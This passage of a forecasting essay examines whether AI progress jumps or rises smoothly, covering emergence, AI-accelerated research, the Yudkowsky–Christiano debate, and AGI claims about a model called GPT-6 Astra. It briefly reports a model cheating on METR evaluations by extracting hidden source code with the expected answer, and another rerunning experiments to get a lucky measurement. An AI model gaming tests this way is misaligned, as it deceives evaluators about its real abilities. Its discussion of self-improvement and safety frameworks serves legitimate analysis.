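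Some of the speed might have been temporary, since developers started with small budgets for reasoning training and could multiply them quickly. But progress had not slowed by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's scores rose about 11 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Steady gains that cross a threshold

A model can also gain an ability suddenly even if it improves at an ordinary pace overall. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero up to a certain size, beyond which scores climbed steeply. Their errors in predicting text fell smoothly as size increased, and that trend did not show where the climb would begin.

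Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring created the jumps. They found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how many characters were wrong, the sudden climb became steady improvement. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

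A task with many steps shows why both sides had a point. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps right, and each step has the same, independent chance of success. Its chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | Finishes a 20-step task | Finishes a 100-step task | Average steps completed before the first mistake, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
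| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 18.0 |

The last column rises fairly evenly, as Schaeffer and his co-authors would expect from a score that gives partial credit. But for a person who needs the whole task done, a model that usually fails becomes one that usually succeeds. For a 100-step task, the model is useless in the first two rows and finishes more than a third of its attempts in the last. Correcting mistakes also helps. If a model with a 95% success rate per step learned to catch and repair half its errors, it would finish the 20-step task 60% of the time instead of 36%.

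Research since 2025 supports parts of both views. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* found that METR's results fit a model much like the one in the table, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and as its failure rate steadily falls, the tasks it can finish get steadily longer.

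In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. On some tasks, a run either succeeded or failed, with little in between, and the probability of success rose smoothly with scale. A chart based on one run at each size could therefore show a sudden leap or steady improvement, depending on chance. If the same holds for frontier models, luck could make one generation jump, because a developer cannot afford to train dozens of copies. This is only a possibility, because the experiments used far smaller models and simpler tasks.

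A small gain in reliability on each step can greatly improve a model's chance of finishing a long task. In a 2026 test by the UK institute, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. If all 32 steps were equally hard, that result would imply a success rate of about 96% on each. A model with a 90% success rate on each step would finish about 3% of its attempts, so it would probably fail all ten.

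All-or-nothing scoring can't explain everything, though. The formal test that Anthropic built from its Firefox attacks gave half marks for a partial result, and Mythos Preview still scored far above Opus 4.6. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. From a few transcripts, Anthropic's staff guessed that Sonnet could recognise those flaws as the most promising but couldn't build an attack from them, and that it explored others once they were gone. A model in that position lacks one necessary ability, and gaining it could make a large difference.

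Thresholds are a weak explanation for a jump in general ability. Tasks differ in length and difficulty, so a steadily improving model passes the thresholds for some of them every month. An index that averages many tasks therefore rises smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold. The index would jump only if many important tasks had about the same threshold. Mowshowitz thinks one threshold, the ability to automate AI research, could matter more than the rest. He finds it highly plausible that AI will cross it suddenly for practical purposes, even if its underlying abilities grow continuously.

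### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help produce its successor sooner. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that this effect had not doubled its rate of progress in the period before Mythos Preview.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who had made their advances without significant help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this, because the details are secret.

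Anthropic's next reason was that the slope up to April 2026 reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, and any AI help with that work must have come from earlier models. Whatever Mythos Preview adds to research will appear only in later models.

Anthropic also argued that making researchers more productive does not speed up research by the same amount, because they also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Answers varied widely, with an average of about fourfold (the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme answers). Anthropic estimated that the overall rate of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain its staff had reported.

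In the first weeks, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Other evidence in the same document supported this conclusion. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. An outside tester gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But it was poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. In one internal case, it ran about 160 more experiments on code it had already optimised, to get a better measurement by chance.

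Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, criticised parts of this reasoning in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought the argument about timing was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. He also found the fourfold figure ambiguous because Anthropic did not publish the survey question. "Four times as productive" might mean that employees would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI is as useful as having everyone think, code and hold meetings four times as fast.

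Greenblatt then calculated what the strong reading would imply. He assumes that research on algorithms depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

speed of algorithmic progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress goes about 2.15 times as fast, because 4^0.55 is about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster employees do not affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to double in speed, labour would have to speed up about 5.3-fold.

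The exponents are his judgement, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows the results of his formula for all three labour exponents, with the exponent for computing power set to 1 minus the labour exponent.

| Labour speed-up | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 times | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
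| 40 times | 2.35 | 5.40 | 9.15 |

The top row is Greenblatt's rough guess at the true speed-up in Anthropic's labour, which would make overall progress only about a fifth faster. The bottom row is Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up needed to double progress, and Greenblatt's formula gives more than double with any of the three exponents. He warns that the formula may fail above a thirtyfold speed-up, where a shortage of computing power could hold researchers back much more. Even so, he says that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling takes only an eightfold speed-up. Greenblatt suspected that the survey mostly captured employees' impressions. If he came to believe in a true fourfold speed-up, he would expect AI that automates coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because models would already be more capable than he thought.

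Even a large speed-up in research takes time to produce a lead. If research suddenly went 1.75 times as fast and the next model came out four months later, that model would be three months ahead of trend. AI-driven research would therefore look like faster progress at first, and would cause a jump within one generation only if the speed-up were enormous.

Later in 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. The ixbt.com article reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, while people still had to edit the rest, and that Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of the company's internal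 tests.

In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, because Gemini models already helped create the next Gemini. Brin's remark and the safety report can both be right, since AI can help a great deal with coding while people still choose the direction, design the experiments and work out why a training run is failing.

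The report's statistical test also does not rule out a moderate effect. Google DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster after April. By Greenblatt's formula, a twofold speed-up in labour would produce that increase if AI assistance were the only cause. With less than a year of data, Google cannot tell whether the faster rise came from AI assistance, chance or its larger budget.

In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6 on a single well-defined research task. If that gain applied to all research work, overall progress would be about 25% faster than with Opus 4.6, according to Greenblatt's formula. The gain probably doesn't apply that widely, because research also includes vague, week-long projects, which Anthropic's staff named as a weakness of Mythos Preview.

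According to an ixbt.com article, specialists at the leading laboratories interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, thought recursive self-improvement would begin in earnest within 3 to 12 months, or sooner if governments did not intervene.

AI Impacts has long been sceptical that such a feedback loop would run away. It argues that positive feedback loops are common but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, so a forecaster needs a strong reason to expect this one to do so. It made this argument before AI wrote most of the code at AI companies. The loop now exists, but its strength is an open question. AI Impacts also said that quantitative models of the loop might change its mind, and Greenblatt's formula is a simple model of this kind.

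### One missing insight

General intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. If so, the first model to use it might leap far beyond its predecessors. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument and gives several reasons people find it attractive. One is that human intelligence evolved relatively quickly. Another is that some people suspect the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go are nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require.

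In a second version of the argument, today's neural networks already contain the key idea and need only more hardware and some adjustment. That version usually implies steady progress, so only an undiscovered idea would cause a jump in the way described here.

AI Impacts replies that discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Simple inventions might cause them more often than others, but the chance for any one would still be low. Believing that intelligence is simpler than anything invented before requires a strong reason, and AI Impacts knows of none. It would change its mind if such a reason emerged and researchers also found that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

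Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has repeatedly said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, that the next innovation "might do a 10x leap in some way", but did not specify what would grow tenfold. In the same interview, Sergey Brin guessed that better algorithms would contribute more than extra computing power. He gave the example of simulating the motion of stars and planets under gravity, where better algorithms have brought larger gains than faster computers.

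Faster, Please's *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes the advances Hassabis had in mind in January 2026, including continual learning (a model keeps learning after its training ends), better memory, and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Most of these can improve gradually, and even a leap in one may do little for overall ability. Gemini 4 Argon can write up to a million tokens in a single answer, fifteen times the earlier limit, but it only matched the frontier.

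Reasoning training is the closest recent example of a missing insight. It put o1 well ahead of the earlier trend, but it came in stages over several months, and rivals adopted it almost at once. A deeper idea might produce a sudden jump, as the ceramic superconductors of 1987 did, but no AI breakthrough since GPT-4 has done so.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued for years about which of these mechanisms will dominate. Christiano expects researchers to find and exploit most improvements as they become possible, so a slightly worse but already very valuable AI should exist before an extremely powerful one. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. At its current growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years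 to double, so even Christiano's "slow" scenario would be faster than any growth in economic history.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a long warning in the economic figures. He thinks general intelligence has a core that a system either has or mostly lacks. Once an AI has that core, or can improve itself, it could far surpass human ability before the economy adjusts. He often compares humans with chimpanzees, which are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

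AI Impacts disputes a version of this comparison with human evolution. Evolution selected for short-term survival and social success, and it is not obvious that humans were much better at those than their ancestors. Engineers who aimed directly at abilities like science and planning could probably have made a chimpanzee-sized brain somewhat worse than a human's at all of them. AI companies aim at such abilities, so their products should pass through those intermediate stages. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. Christiano's argument is stronger on both points, unless the core that Yudkowsky describes exists.

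In late 2021 the two men looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts differed, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, so someone who had been undecided between them should have moved to about two to one in his favour. This is only modest evidence for discontinuous progress, because progress can be faster than Christiano expected and still be continuous.

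The general indices of 2026 fit Christiano's picture better. The frontier on the ECI rose in a nearly straight line through the spring, and Mythos Preview's small lead was gone by the summer. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and partner universities, presents a similar view, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (*Por que a AGI pode não chegar como 'momento ChatGPT'*, 2026). The researchers expect a series of changes rather than one leap when AI reaches human level, though they do not rule out continued acceleration, or a plateau before the end of the decade.

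But Yudkowsky never predicted that every release would be a jump. Mowshowitz recalls Yudkowsky's metaphor of a ladder on which each step holds five times as much gold as the last and one unknown step kills everyone. A person who has climbed several steps safely has learned little about the next one. This view is hard to test, since any amount of smooth progress is compatible with it until a jump happens. Christiano's economic prediction is easier to test, but there isn't enough evidence yet because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

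AI research may settle the dispute sooner, because both men expect it to speed up but disagree about how abruptly. Greenblatt guesses that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.2 in the spring of 2026. A rise to 1.5, then 2, then 3 over several model generations would mean Christiano was right about the field where a jump would matter most, while a rise from below 2 to 10 in a single generation would mean Yudkowsky was right.

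## Whether a jump in scores is a jump toward AGI

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an ordinary release. It scored 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and within a point of the trend for early September 2026, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Yet at the launch, OpenAI's president suggested that people might one day say AGI arrived with this model. The index can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because no score on it marks AGI, and Astra qualifies under some of the main definitions but not others.

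### What would count as AGI

The people who coined the term "AGI" cared mainly about breadth. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 to little notice. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it again for machines with general abilities, because "AI" had come to cover everything from chess programs to spam filters.

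A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were weak but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023, based on breadth alone, that AGI already existed. Most people now also expect AGI to be highly capable, but they disagree about what it should be able to do.

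OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". By this definition, a system must do many kinds of jobs well and without constant direction. For years the definition also had financial consequences, because Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates.

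ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The idea comes from François Chollet, who created the first of these benchmarks and argued in 2019 that a system shows intelligence by learning things nobody has taught it, regardless of how much it already knows.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a profile that divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and compared models with ordinary people on each. According to Huxiu, they found that the best models are better than most people at mathematics, factual memory and pattern recognition, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations.

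A release can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a model that, when asked to play chess, downloads a chess program and relays its moves. The model passes a test of useful results, since a customer who wants to win gets superhuman play, but it fails a test of learning because it has learned nothing about chess. Its result on a cognitive profile depends on whether the examiners let it use the internet.

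### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 3 September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model. He stressed that the model can operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person. When a reporter asked if this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft contract and had become more of a guiding idea. OpenAI did not claim AGI in its launch materials.

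A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He also used the post to advertise Nvidia's products, writing that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that 400,000 more processors were on the way.

Brockman's colleagues had recently given different answers. Sam Altman had told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have, before the end of 2026, an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

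Outside experts were sceptical for different reasons. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A better model could overcome that objection. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies how people evaluate AI, raised one that would apply to any model, which is that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against. She pointed out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

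### ARC-AGI-3 and how efficiently Astra learns

The claim for Astra is strongest under the learning definition. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, then took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. It scores models on whether they finish and on how few actions they need.

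ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for the same model in two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
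|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter adds 36 points to Astra's score. The adapter matters more than reasoning effort, since Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard set-up at maximum effort. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their efficiency advantage for longer.

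Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, but Sol's score came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), which corrects the site's earlier coverage, gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large gain in eight weeks. OpenAI's launch table also lists 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If that score also came from the standard set-up, Astra roughly doubled the best previous score in the table, which is a better measure of how far the frontier moved.

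The adapter seems the fairer set-up for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered their own previous moves. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

Even a perfect score would not have met ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a person can learn. These games are small and closed, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities but did not claim it was AGI.

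### Economically valuable work

Under the charter's definition, the evidence for Astra is more mixed. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that span several programs, it scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for Sol and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. That is a large gain, but Astra still failed more often than it succeeded. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic professional tasks, it scored 59.3%, less than four points above Opus 5.

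GDPval, which consists of real workplace tasks from 44 occupations, may be the benchmark closest to the definition. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on it. The Live Science article also reports that OpenAI changed several published scores after the launch, at one point lowering Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0% before changing it back.

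Early users of Astra were more impressed. The newsletter Latent Space tried it on every practical task its writers could think of and judged it one of a new class of models that are capable AI engineers in their own right. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found that it could work on one complex project for days. Huxiu cautions that nearly all the glowing examples came from people with early access or from OpenAI's partners.

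Headline time horizons are a poor guide to reliability, which matters a great deal for work, because they use a 50% success rate. Huxiu reports that Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises to 80%. This looks like a mix-up, because 12 hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as Timothy Lee reported, and METR had no figure for Astra when the model came out. METR had no sound figure for Sol either, because the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

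The table gives METR's estimates for earlier models, as first published, to show how large the drop can be. In August 2025 a forum commenter, tdko, compared the estimates for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

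If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon (the length of task it completes four times out of five) would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are larger. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled but the 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes, so an employer who needs dependable work would hardly have noticed the difference. The gap isn't always so wide. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, against at least 16 hours at 50%.

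METR gives several reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. Most of the tasks are software tasks that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. Naam's comparison with company data suggests that these differences matter a lot. At 80% success, models handled tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's own work, and about 16 minutes in OpenAI's after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards.

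### A saturated mathematics test and an uneven profile

Mathematics is Astra's strongest subject. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems by professional mathematicians, some of which could take an expert weeks. Epoch AI tests models on 48 of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, published when GPT-5 Pro took the record with 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On a revised version, OpenAI's launch table gives Sol 83.0%, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 87.8%, and Astra 97.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came before Astra, and Astra could have gained at most 12.2 points over Fable 5.1, however good it was.

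OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro and found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. An unfair advantage would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

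Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later, harder benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has $300 of computing and 72 hours for each problem, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in all, Astra solved five. Any solution is a new mathematical result, so solving 3% of these problems may be more impressive than solving 98% of Tier 4.

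Astra improved unevenly in other subjects. On a test of converting printed string quartets into digital scores, it reached 0.84 out of 1, up from Sol's 0.19. But on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 57.2%, almost eight points below Fable 5.1. Lee's breakdown of the ECI gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. Gains in a model's strongest subjects do not help it pass a test that requires human-level ability in every faculty.

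### The same argument about o3

People had made a similar claim about an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which the company announced on 20 December 2024. It did so well on the original ARC-AGI benchmark that some people immediately asked whether it was AGI. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reports that Chollet said no, because o3 still failed a fair number of simple tasks. ARC Prize called o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and used nearly the same phrase for Astra 21 months later.

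People made the claims again when OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and Mollick called it a "jagged AGI", meaning one with very uneven abilities. Others saw only a small improvement.

On the ECI, o3 was about a month ahead of the trend for reasoning models at its release, and GPT-5 passed it in August. Epoch AI's results for o3 on FrontierMath also differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

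The best models all score about 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that started the argument, so it no longer separates them. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, is almost as saturated, with scores of 89% to 95%. Brockman dates the creation of AGI to "about this time" in September 2026, which implies that he no longer thinks o3 was AGI, if he ever did. Nobody refuted the claims about o3, but they faded because newer models made it look ordinary.

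### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In their essay, written during the debate over o3, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a better version of o3 might meet some definitions of AGI. They argue that even then, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see the explosion and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI to arrive so visibly or have such immediate effects. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because companies had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at the same pace, however fast models improve.

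They also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do in a test, from its power, which is what people allow it to do in the world, such as spending money or running experiments without approval. People choose how much power to grant, so a rise in capability doesn't by itself make AI uncontrollable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that people will be able to identify AGI only in hindsight, once they have seen its effects, because each kind of definition has a problem. Definitions based on economic effects can't be tested in a laboratory because they describe the state of the world. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. Definitions based on humanlike understanding require knowing what happens inside the system, which is hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage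 companies to chase the scores.

Much of the essay's argument holds up well. Astra met a demanding test of efficient learning, yet ARC Prize would not call it AGI, and OpenAI's own leaders disagreed. The weak point is its subtitle's claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Someone can agree that the label "AGI" is useless and still think some particular ability would change a great deal quickly.

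### Thresholds that matter under any name

Hacking is one such ability. OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, because the model could find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems. On a test made from flaws disclosed in the previous three months, which Astra is unlikely to have seen in training, it succeeded 39.0% of the time, against 5.5% for Sol. OpenAI responded by making the public version refuse to write working attacks, a decision that did not depend on whether Astra was AGI.

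Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI withheld power from a capable system, as they recommend. But they also argue that AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, because hundreds of thousands of specialists in private companies can't keep secrets. If they are right, other developers will soon have models with the same skill, and some may impose no limits. Attackers also don't have to wait decades for businesses to reorganise, because the software they target is already widely used.

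AI research is the other likely threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede more here. They accept that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, that it could cause some sudden effects, and that early warning systems are worth having. They insist only that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since AGI and self-improving AI could each arrive without the other.

METR tested for this threshold at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,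 who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, and the company said in August that it had not reached that rate. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. If so, it happened without a launch event. The faster rate began around October 2025, months before Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz argues from Anthropic's unreleased models that Mythos was not a one-off step in otherwise steady progress.

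The argument about slow adoption does not apply inside AI companies, where the people who build the tools are also the first to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Adoption at that pace leaves little delay between a new ability and its effects on research.

### The weakest link

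The same OpenAI report also shows why people are still central to that research. AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would complete all three about 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that to only about 9%, while raising the weakest skill from 25% to 79% would instead raise it to about 22%.

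This is the weakest-link argument. A job requires many abilities, so an enormous gain in some of them may change little while another is missing. When the last one arrives, the effect can be large even if the improvement is small. Suppose AI does part of a job without any help and people do the rest at their usual speed:

| Share of the job that AI does | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|
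| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No human work needed |

A model that takes over the first half of the job doubles output. One that raises AI's share from 90% to 99% takes over much less additional work, but multiplies output by ten. A real company's output would rise less, because other factors, such as demand or computing power, would limit it.

Judgement appears to be one of the missing abilities. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Huxiu reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Vision has been another weak point. METR (2026) summarises an earlier follow-up to its original time horizon paper, which found that time horizons for tasks done by looking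 at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. That gap may be closing, since Astra scored 92.7% on a test of locating items on a screen, up from Sol's 76.9%.

Adding a missing ability doesn't always require a new model. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra struggled to keep track of its own reasoning between moves, and software added around it fixed most of the problem without changing the model. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) argues from this case that people should evaluate whole systems, including memory, tools and permissions. On that view, the last missing piece of AGI could arrive when a company connects a model to its customer database, with no change in any benchmark score.

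Jobs also have different weak links, so AI is unlikely to automate them all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will be able to automate most tasks in some sectors much earlier than in others, and people can move to the tasks that remain. Across the whole economy, many separate jumps could add up to a fairly smooth rise.

AI research is the exception that could matter most, because a jump there would speed up progress on the other missing abilities. Reinforcement learning has brought fast gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, so a model that gained good research judgement might not get unusually high scores at release.

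## What a jump does to safety testing and release decisions

A developer can release a model without settling whether it is AGI, but must decide whether it is too dangerous to release. The largest AI companies use a safety framework to help make this decision. The framework is a published set of rules that ties tests and safeguards to levels of capability. A company picks an ability that could cause great harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. Staff can't test that ability directly, so they choose safer tasks that require similar skills. A model that does badly on these tasks needs no special safeguards. As scores approach the threshold, the company has to prepare safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better security for the model's weights.

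This system depends on steady progress in two ways. A test covers one model on one day, but the company keeps improving that model and training new ones, so the result has to hold until the next test. Safeguards also take months to build, so the company has to forecast when it will need them. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in post-training. Both schedules rely on models not becoming much more dangerous between tests.

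### Approximate continuity

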